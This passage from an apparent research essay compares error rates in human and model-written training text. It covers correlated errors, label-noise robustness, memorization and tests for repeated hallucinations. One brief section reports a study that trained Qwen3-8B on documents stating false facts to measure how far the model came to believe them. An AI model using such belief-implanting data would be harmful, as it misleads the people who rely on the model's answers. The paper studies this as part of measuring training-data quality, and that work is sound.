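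Comparisons between models and people need the same care. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence refuted 1.2 percent of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. That is lower than Wikipedia's 3.3 percent, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate, because the judge could neither confirm nor refute another 30.5 percent of the model's claims. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper, warns that a lack of evidence doesn't make a claim false. So even if the judge made no mistakes, the model's claim error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

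### People and models on the same subjects

A fair test has people and models write about the same subjects and gives both sets of text to the same graders, who don't know which is which. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. At FutureHouse, a nonprofit, they built WikiCrow, a system that searches the scientific literature and writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. They had it write 240 articles on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. Then they drew 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles, shuffled them and gave them to experts to grade.

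The graders judged whether each statement had a citation and whether it was "correct according to the literature that it cites", as quoted in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"* (Bayer, 2024). They found that 13.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements cited a source that didn't support them, compared with 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. A further 3.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6 percent of Wikipedia's had no citation.

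These percentages count both false claims and true claims that cite the wrong paper, so Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the unsupported statements into the two kinds. They classed a statement as a reasoning error if it contradicted its sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them. They found 12 reasoning errors among 171 WikiCrow statements (7.0 percent) and 26 among 169 Wikipedia statements (15.4 percent). The difference of about 8 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 15, so WikiCrow's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Wikipedia's error rate per statement is 2.2 times WikiCrow's, but WikiCrow's articles are 37 percent longer. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a Wikipedia article contains about 1.6 times as many reasoning errors as a WikiCrow article.

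Bayer, who reviewed the study for Wikipedia's newsletter, points out that the graders' rules were looser than Wikipedia's own. They accepted a statement without direct support if an undergraduate biologist would know it. The same rule applied to both WikiCrow's articles and Wikipedia's, and Bayer still found the result remarkable. A more serious limit is that WikiCrow reads papers before it writes, at a cost of about $4.48 per article. At that price, a hundred million documents would cost nearly $450 million. Skarlinski and colleagues expected that a model like GPT-4 would still hallucinate at high rates if it wrote gene articles on its own. Their result is good evidence about careful writing from sources with 2024 models, but hardly any evidence about a generator writing from memory.

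Using the same graders doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), annotators marked errors in news-style passages by GPT-3 and by people. At its best setting, GPT-3 seemed to make errors about as often as the human writers. The researchers then re-examined 160 marked errors, half from each source, and estimated that 48 percent of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9 percent on the human text. With equal numbers of marks, GPT-3 would have had about five real errors for every human one. Some of the marks on the human articles were for debris left by converting web pages to plain text. A grader who finds few real errors in a text may start to flag harmless things. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and many of the errors were of grammar and repetition, but the same bias could affect a comparison of factual errors.

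Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison, without matching subjects, in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled new English web pages from the Internet Archive, covering 33 months from August 2022, and tested whether months with more AI text also had more false statements. Human fact-checkers reviewed claims taken from the pages, according to heise online's *Study: One-third of new websites are AI-generated*. The correlation was −0.19, which is not statistically significant. Most of the American adults the team surveyed had expected falsehoods to increase.

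The finding is stronger evidence against a large increase in false claims than against a moderate one. With 33 monthly samples, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.2. Suppose 3 percent of the claims on human pages and 5 percent of those on AI pages are false. As AI pages went from none to 35 percent of the total, the overall rate would rise only from 3 to 3.7 percent, which monthly samples could easily miss.

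### Learning from imperfect human text

These measurements are uneven, but they show that human text also contains errors. For gene articles in 2024, the human version had a higher error rate than the model-written version. Someone who rejects a model-written corpus because 2 percent of its claims are false therefore needs evidence that the replacement would have fewer errors.

Models have also learned well from human text that contains errors. ChatGPT's biographies from 2023 were least accurate about obscure people, who appeared least in its training text, which suggests that missing facts hurt accuracy more than false ones did. The false ones may still have done some harm, and measuring it would require training a second model on the same text with the errors removed.

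Human errors also affect the tests researchers give models. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that people labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that for 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported, another passage in Wikipedia contradicts the claim. A model that relies on the other passage would be marked wrong, even if that passage is correct. When a model's claim error rate is around 1 percent, mistakes in the reference work can account for a good part of the errors a checker reports.

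### What equal error rates can hide

Even if a careful study found that 2 percent of the claims were wrong in both a human corpus and a model-written one, the two could have very different effects on a student.

People and models might make different kinds of errors. Iwamoto and colleagues compared the Nikkei corrections with 620 hallucinated answers from two collections. Wrong characters, wrong numbers of digits and wrong units made up 49 of the 234 corrections, about a fifth, but only one of the hallucinations. The models typically replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, or a number with one of the same length. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the hallucinations are short answers to questions and researchers deliberately induced those in one collection. Still, it fits the observation by Hagar and colleagues and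 by Niimi that a model's mistakes tend to be plausible.

Plausible mistakes are harder to filter out than obvious ones. A world record for human body weight of "635 g" is obviously wrong, since the unit should be kilograms, but a sentence that names the wrong prime minister can look correct. In tests on artificial errors, GPT-5.4 without access to search was relatively good at spotting wrong units and digits. A filter probably wouldn't clean up human text either. On 147 real Nikkei errors, GPT-5.4 scored only 16.9 percent on F1, a measure that is low if a system misses many errors or raises many false alarms.

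The corpora might also cover different subjects. Wikipedia had full articles on only 3,639 of 19,255 human protein-coding genes by FutureHouse's count, so the WikiCrow comparison left out more than four-fifths of them. People tend not to write about a gene until they have something to say about it, while a generator will write about any gene on a list. In Saeed and Razniewski's experiment, Wikipedia covered only 56.7 percent of the subjects the models chose. There is less human text on the remaining subjects to offset a false claim.

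Later readers correct some human errors. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors had resolved many of the contradictions they had once tagged, so a developer can get a better text by downloading a newer copy. Eight experienced editors found 65 percent more contradictions with CLAIRE than with their usual tools in the same amount of time. Correction is rare elsewhere, as in the newspapers Maier studied, and the medical literature is no more accurate about its sources than it was in the 1980s. Normally nobody reads a synthetic corpus before a developer trains on it, although the developer could pay people to do so.

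Human text also carries signs of how far to trust it, such as the publisher, the author and the references, but these signs are fairly weak. Baethge and Jergas found fewer misquotations in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, but the correlation was only −0.25. WikiCrow's citations were also more reliable than Wikipedia's. The cited source supported the statement 86 percent of the time in WikiCrow, compared with 71 percent in Wikipedia. Text that a generator writes from memory, without references, gives a reader or a filter much less evidence of how far to trust it.

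The most important difference is whether writers make their mistakes independently. Imagine 100 facts, each stated in 100 texts. In the first corpus, 2 of the 100 texts are wrong about each fact. In the second, all 100 texts are right about 98 of the facts and wrong about the other two. Both corpora have 200 false statements out of 10,000, a claim error rate of 2 percent. A student model that learned the most common answer would get every fact right from the first corpus and two facts wrong from the second. Estimating the error rate from a random sample of single claims, however large, would not distinguish the two corpora.

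Dolezal and colleagues have some indirect evidence that AI pages are less independent of one another than human pages are. On a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, two AI-written or AI-assisted pages were on average 33 percent more alike than two human pages. But the scores were low for both groups (0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages), and pages can resemble each other because they cover the same subjects. The measure doesn't show whether they share mistakes.

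### Human authors copy errors too

People's errors aren't independent either. Newspapers print the same agency story, websites copy each other, and popular misconceptions are widely repeated. The medical studies document one way this happens. Baethge and Jergas found that 5.3 percent of quotations were second-hand, meaning that the author cited a review or another later paper for something an earlier study had found. Mogull estimated 10.4 percent. If the later paper garbled the finding, everyone who relies on it will repeat the error. Mogull lists ten studies that each followed a single "fact" through the medical literature.

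This reply is correct but incomplete. A developer can't assume that errors in human text are random, and on a widespread myth a well-trained model may be more accurate than the average web page. But copying between people is usually partial. One author has to read another, directly or through intermediaries, and some authors go back to the original or use a different source. The rates of second-hand citation suggest that most medical authors at least cite the original, although some may have copied the reference without reading the paper. Two documents from the same generator, however, share a source even if neither draws on the other.

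Copied human text is also easier to find. Developers routinely remove duplicate and near-duplicate pages from a corpus, which gets rid of most reprinted agency stories and any mistakes in them. If a generator states the same wrong date in a thousand differently worded documents, a search for duplicates won't catch them.

Rephrased text falls between the two, because many of its mistakes come from the people who wrote its sources. The mistakes in a corpus made by rewriting a million pages by a million different people could therefore keep much of the independence of mistakes on the human web. Rewriting the same few thousand pages many times would repeat their mistakes each time.

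This evidence does not show how large the difference is between human and model authors, because every figure in the table treats errors one at a time. Measuring the difference would require collecting many statements of the same fact, from different people and from different runs of a model, and counting how often the wrong ones agree.

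## When errors average out

When documents disagree about a fact, the training objective determines what the student learns from them. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a share pᵢ of the texts that begin "The treaty was signed in" continue with year i, and the student gives that year a probability of qᵢ. Its average penalty is

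L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

This is the sum of a fixed amount, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and a second term, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when every qᵢ equals pᵢ and positive otherwise. The student therefore gets the lowest penalty by reproducing the frequencies in its data. If 70 percent of the texts give 1848 and 30 percent give 1849, a student that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61. A student that puts 99 percent on 1848 and 1 percent on 1849 has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is large on every text that gives 1849. Training discourages that much certainty even when 1848 is correct.

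A student that always gives its most probable answer will be right as long as the correct year is more common than any single wrong one, even if most of the texts are wrong. If 40 percent of the texts have the right year and the rest are spread evenly over 30 wrong years, the right year is 20 times as common as each wrong one. Krestnikov points out that if half the texts are correct and the errors take N equally common forms, a student that matches frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each false form 0.5/N.

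*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* directly tests whether false facts average out. The researchers built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so GPT-2, the model they fine-tuned, couldn't have learned any of them in pretraining. They then simulated experts who each had a copy of the network with some names randomly swapped for others of the same type. When GPT-2 learned from 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, it still answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

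Each simulated expert repeated its mistakes from one paragraph to the next. The student therefore learned so much because there were 100 experts, not because they wrote ten million paragraphs.

A student model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is the most common in its training text. Models write one token at a time, so the probabilities of wrong answers that start with the same token add up. Suppose 40 percent of texts correctly name Sacramento as the capital of California, and 20 percent each name San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco. If "San" is a single token, it has a probability of 60 percent, and a student that always picks the most likely token will name a wrong city. The student's probabilities also depend on the style of the text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting statements and found that the models learned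 faster from formal texts with few spelling errors, and favored those texts in conflicts. Fluent model-written text might therefore influence a student more than its frequency alone would suggest.

### Mislabeled pictures

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) had already studied this question with pictures in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They took handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. With 100 added, a trained network still recognized 91 percent of new digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the wrong digits. That small difference was enough for the network to learn the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random labels push the network's weights in different directions and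 roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way.

This tolerance for errors requires a lot of data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The training set therefore had to grow from about 22,000 pictures to about 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues added noise in these experiments without removing any correct examples, and they found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. A developer who replaces accurate text with inaccurate text, within a fixed number of tokens, loses correct examples as well as gaining wrong ones.

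Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved how much noise a network can tolerate. Suppose there are K possible labels, a label is wrong with probability α, and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 labels. The right label is then the most common one if

1 − α > α/(K − 1), or equivalently α < (K − 1)/K.

The threshold is 90 percent for ten digits and 50 percent for two labels. Below it, a network trained on the noisy labels eventually does as well as the best possible classifier. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network whose estimated probabilities converge on the true frequencies. The convergence results that Priebe and colleagues cite cover fully connected and convolutional networks, not the transformers used in chatbots.

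In text, the share of errors needed to make a wrong answer more common than the right one depends heavily on how many answers are possible. A year has hundreds of plausible wrong values, so if errors were spread evenly among them, well over 90 percent of statements could be wrong before any one wrong year became more common than the right one. A yes-or-no claim, such as whether a drug raises blood pressure, has only one wrong answer, so every error repeats it and the threshold falls to 50 percent.

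Real errors usually favor some wrong answers over others. Rolnick and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by training on 20 noisy labels for every clean one and making one wrong digit more common than the rest. Accuracy stayed close to the level for evenly spread errors until that wrong digit was about as common as the right one. Priebe and colleagues changed labels only to the next digit, so a 3 could only be mislabeled as a 4, and the network stayed accurate until about half the labels were wrong.

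With two labels, the guarantee can fail earlier if one label is wrong more often than the other. If 30 percent of the labels for one class are wrong and 10 percent for the other, the classifier's error rate can be twice the best achievable, even with unlimited data, according to a 1992 result that Priebe and colleagues build on.

### One fact in several documents

The benefit of more documents is easy to calculate for a single fact. Suppose each document has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong documents give the same wrong answer. That is the least favorable case, because scattered errors would be easier to outvote. With three documents, the errors win if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

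3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

| Documents per fact | Chance that most are wrong | Facts affected out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 856 |
| 10 | 0.015% | 15 |

With ten documents, another 149 facts out of 100,000 end in a five-to-five tie. Even if the student got half of those wrong, its error rate would be below 0.1 percent, less than a hundredth of the error rate in the documents. This is the strongest form of the averaging argument, and it assumes that the documents' errors are independent.

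### Correlated documents

Now suppose the errors in any two documents have a correlation ρ. If one document is wrong about a fact, the chance that another is also wrong rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 10 percent and ρ = 0.05, it rises to 14.5 percent, an increase that a casual check could easily miss.

But this small correlation greatly reduces the value of additional documents. Across facts, the share of n documents that are wrong has a variance of

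p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent documents, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Documents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If the errors in different documents have a correlation of ρ = 0.05, 100 documents average out errors about as well as 17 independent ones. Another 900 documents raise that equivalent number by less than 3, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

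However, the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority is right, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns. That paper applies the same formula to models that judge text, and counts ten models with an average correlation of 0.21 as about 3.5 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with unlimited voters, the majority goes wrong only where shared causes push the error rate above one half. Two imaginary corpora, both with an error rate of 10 percent and ρ = 0.05, show how much this matters.

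- In one corpus, half the facts have an error rate of 3.3 percent and the other half 16.7 percent. With enough documents, the majority is right about every fact.
- In the other corpus, every document is wrong about 0.55 percent of the facts, and the remaining facts have an error rate of 9.5 percent. However many documents the developer adds, the majority stays wrong about one fact in 180.

Twenty independent documents would have a wrong majority on fewer than one fact in a million. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a bell-curve approximation to convert the effective number into a majority error rate. The result here is about one in a billion, which is close enough for the first corpus but far too low for the second.

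Real corpora probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), shared and individual influences on each voter both follow bell curves. An unlimited majority then still has an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r),

where a is the accuracy of a single voter, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the underlying influences (a different quantity from ρ). For documents that are 90 percent accurate, the remaining error rate is 0.2 percent if r is 0.2 and 3.5 percent if r is 0.5.

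A high ρ does less harm than it seems to when documents make different mistakes. The correlation measures only whether documents are wrong about the same facts, and they can be wrong in different ways. If 80 out of 100 documents are wrong about an obscure person's birthplace but name 80 different towns, the correct answer is still the most common, with 20 documents. Anyone judging a corpus therefore needs to know how often documents give the same wrong answer, as well as how often they are wrong about the same fact.

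### Sampling brings the errors back

These calculations assume the low temperature that Zhang and colleagues found necessary for a majority vote. At a temperature of 1, the student samples answers from its learned probabilities, so training on ten thousand independent documents with a 10 percent error rate produces a student that is also wrong 10 percent of the time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of the individual experts.

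Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 90 to 10 between the truth and a single error becomes about 99 to 1. If the same 10 percent is spread evenly over ten different errors, their combined share falls to about 0.1 percent.

This matters when the student later becomes a generator. Developers want varied training text, and raising the temperature is an easy way to get it. But a generator sampling at temperature 1 passes on errors that it would have avoided by giving its most probable answer.

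### Facts stated once or twice

When a fact appears in only one document, no other document can correct an error in it. Adding a second document doesn't help much. With a 10 percent error rate, both documents are wrong 1 percent of the time and they disagree 18 percent of the time. A student that resolves disagreements at random will get 10 percent of the facts wrong, the same as with one document.

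Many facts about obscure people are in this position, and a generator writing from memory is most likely to get those facts wrong. It makes the fewest errors on famous subjects, where they would do the least harm.

A single false document may not have much effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. But Qwen3-8B had already been pretrained, so it may have learned the correct version of some of these facts. A student that first encounters a fact in its false version has no earlier knowledge to contradict it.

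### Memorized errors

Large models can also memorize individual documents. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised the models' scores on three of the tests. The larger model memorized items after fewer copies.

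Other work also finds more memorization in larger models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the memorization rate rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures to recall passages word for word. By extrapolation, a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, although nobody in that study trained one that large.

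Wei and colleagues found that a model memorized the same items less when they were in a corpus of 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They also found that the final model had forgotten items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but remembered items from the last quarter better than items spread over the whole run. An isolated error is therefore more likely to be remembered if it appears near the end of pretraining.

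A model can memorize a sentence without treating it as true. It might reproduce a wrong date when given the opening of the page where the date appeared, yet give the right date when asked directly. In *Hubble*, memorizing questions from one reasoning test didn't help the models answer the same questions in another format. But rewording makes memorized information easier to use. When biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled personal details from a name alone better if it had trained on different paraphrases instead of exact copies. Model-written text often restates the same fact in different words, so its errors could become usable knowledge in the same way.

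### Storage wasted on random facts

Random errors can harm a student model even when it never repeats them, because they take up training effort and storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and found that the models could store at most about 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit for facts seen 100 times.

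They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", meaning random biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing too rarely to learn. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts was a twentieth of what it had been without junk. More training recovered most of the loss. The capacity rose to a third of the junk-free figure after 300 exposures and to about three-quarters after 1,000. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did not affect the model's capacity for useful facts.

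This suggests a trade-off between scattered and repeated errors. Scattered errors are the easiest for correct claims to outnumber, but each one is new information that may take up the student's capacity. A repeated error takes up little capacity but is more likely to be learned. The experiment overstates the harm for an ordinary corpus, where perhaps a few percent of claims are false. Its junk biographies were also accurate about the invented people they described and never contradicted the useful ones, so only their volume had an effect.

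Allen-Zhu and Li cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold by putting a special marker before each useful document. The model evidently learned to prioritize marked text without being told what the marker meant. A website's name at the top of a page could have the same effect.

### Pretraining on random tokens

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested a cruder kind of noise, random tokens like the gibberish left by broken web pages. They mixed it into an 8-billion-token collection of web text and trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Cross-entropy on clean text rose by only about 1 percent when 20 percent of the data was noise, and by 0.2 percent when 5 percent was. On four tests, simple classifiers built on the models averaged 71.3 percent when the pretraining data was 20 percent noise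 and 71.2 percent when it had none.

Larger models were less stable when trained on noisy text. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Garg and colleagues trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 runs per setting. They counted how many runs diverged, meaning that the cross-entropy jumped and stayed high. None did on clean text. With a 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged at 30 percent noise and all did at 70 percent. Models with more layers diverged more easily. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise.

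The type of noise explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ru and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary, while Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that noise made from only five different tokens caused far more divergence. QK-layernorm, a change to the network that keeps certain internal values from growing too large, prevented all of the divergence in their 540-million-parameter model. Removing the noise was still better, because even stable runs predicted clean text less well as the noise increased.

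Neither study shows how false statements in training text affect a model. Ru and colleagues explain their small effect by assuming that no passage of gibberish starts the same way as a passage of clean text. A model can then recognize gibberish from its opening tokens and predict more of it, while its predictions for ordinary English barely change. This assumption fails for fluent false claims, which can start the same way as true ones. "The treaty was signed in" can be followed by the right year or a wrong one, and any probability the student gives to the wrong year leaves less for the right one.

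Rolnick and colleagues saw the same contrast in image classification. Adding images of pure static with random labels didn't lower accuracy. Mislabeled photographs from the network's own training set hurt accuracy about twice as much as mislabeled photographs from a similar dataset. The noise did more harm the more it resembled the real examples, and a well-written false sentence looks almost exactly like a true one.

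Cross-entropy is also a poor way to detect such damage, because a wrong year may change only one or two tokens in a document of several hundred. A student model could learn thousands of false dates while its average cross-entropy on clean text hardly changed, so finding these errors requires asking it about the facts directly.

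## Finding out whether hallucinations are random or systematic

A model may be wrong about a fact because its training text never mentioned it, because the model is badly suited to the question, or because the training text was wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* discusses all three causes. The cause affects whether we should expect the model to repeat the error in its next document.

### Where wrong answers come from

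The paper's central proof turns a language model into a test of truth. A statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability, which is one divided by the number of plausible false statements. If half the test statements are valid and half are false, the model's error rate when it writes is at least

2 × (share of statements the test misjudges) − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements. The term δ measures how far the total probability above the threshold differs from the share those statements have in the source of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its cross-entropy simply by scaling those probabilities up or down. For birthdays V/E is small too, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from the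 rest, so it will often write a false one.

For facts that follow no pattern, the paper derives a simpler rule, that the error rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms, apart from δ, lower that figure by only about one percentage point. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the training text, by an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. The birthdays the model gets wrong are therefore not necessarily the ones that appear once. The rule applies to a model straight after pretraining, since later training can teach it to decline to answer.

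When a fact is missing, nothing in the training text favors one wrong answer over another, so a model's guesses should vary. Asked three times for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three unrelated wrong answers, including an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". But a model that knows nothing about a person may still favor a common surname or a date like January 1, and can then give the same answer for many different people.

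A model is more likely to repeat the same error when it is badly suited to the question. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Models should also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text.

### Testing for repetition

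An error doesn't reveal its own cause, so someone judging a generator has to test whether it recurs.

1. Ask the same question many times, at the temperature the generator used to write the corpus.
2. Reword the question, or ask for the fact in a different kind of document. A corpus states facts in many contexts, and some wrong answers depend on the wording.
3. Ask other models. If they make the same error, mixing text from several generators won't dilute it.
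4. Look for a pattern in the wrong answers. Errors that never take the same form twice can still follow a rule, such as leaving out the hyphen in every name.

The first three tests call for the same calculation, the chance that two wrong answers to a question agree. If wrong answer i makes up a share wᵢ of all the wrong answers, that chance is

A = Σ wᵢ².

Errors count as random if no rule predicts them and A, the share of pairs of wrong answers that agree, is close to what blind guessing would give. That is 1/3 for a question with three wrong options and 1/364 for a birthday. Few real errors are that random, so it also matters whether the most common wrong answer appears more often than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right year in 8 of 20 runs. If the 12 wrong years all differ, the right year is easily the most common answer. If nine of them are the same and the other three all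 differ, A is 55 percent and the most common answer is a wrong year, with nine runs against eight.

Three different birthdays are too small a sample to show that the errors are random, because a model that chose evenly among only five wrong dates would also give three different ones 48 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3's ten letter counts are more informative. They took only two values, so at least 44 percent of the pairs agreed.

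An answer can also change from run to run without being random in this sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed used for sampling. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. If G12D is the only wrong answer the model gives, A equals 1, and the errors about this fact in a thousand of its documents would all be the same.

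### Repetition within one model

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 if they all differ. Entropy predicted wrong answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a main category of error. One model gave a different function for the protein STARD10 in each answer, including organizing the cell's internal skeleton and suppressing genetic recombination.

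This method misses errors that the model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The entropy method had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, no better than guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. Under this strict definition, a wrong answer that the model gives 90 percent of the time would appear in all 15 samples only about a fifth of the time, so the definition counts many errors that the model usually repeats as inconsistent.

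Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A better generator can therefore have a lower error rate but a higher share of systematic errors. For example, if inconsistent errors fell from 20 to 5 percent of answers while self-consistent ones stayed at 5 percent, the self-consistent share of all errors would rise from a fifth to a half.

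Models sometimes call for software packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name, that don't exist. These invented packages are a convenient test case because a program can look up every name in a public registry. In a study of models from 2023 and 2024, researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases, never in 39 percent, and some of the time in the rest.

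This sample favors persistent names. A name that a prompt produces every time is ten times as likely to be sampled as one it produces a tenth of the time. That is the right weighting for judging a corpus, because persistent names also appear more often there.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the package study on five newer models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of their package references were to packages that don't exist. He ran each prompt only once per model, so his study doesn't test whether the ten-run result holds for these models. But the models did repeat some invented names across different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 references to 605 nonexistent packages, an average of nearly two per name.

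The choice of prompts greatly affects how many hallucinations appear. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) reports almost no invented packages when six models worked on 189 realistic Python tasks. The researchers had to add prompts asking for obscure libraries to get a useful number of errors.

Random sampling explains little of why models invent packages in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that one model's rate of invented crates stayed between 20.65 and 21.10 percent as the temperature rose from 0 to 5. If random sampling caused the inventions, they should have been rarer at a temperature of 0.

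Kalai and colleagues tested a filter in which the model answered each question twice and declined to respond if its answers disagreed. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced errors for all four of the leading models they tested, though it also removed some correct answers. The filter catches errors that vary between runs but misses those that recur, so a corpus filtered this way will have fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be systematic.

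### Agreement between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
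| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The baseline is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the baseline. Some pairs are closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. But two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87 percent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found that wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are correlated across models.

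Blind guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. When two models with nothing in common both get a four-option question wrong, they would still agree more than a third of the time for this reason. They would agree 60 percent of the time if one option attracted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. For training text, the reason for the agreement matters less than the fact that one false answer dominates.

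Agreement was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions.

Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models make the same errors in ordinary prose, because the tests supply wrong answers to choose from, while a model writing freely has to produce its own. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That figure isn't directly comparable with Kim's, because it includes questions that Llama answered correctly. If Llama was wrong on a quarter of the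 questions, for example, the two models would have given the same answer on 38 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

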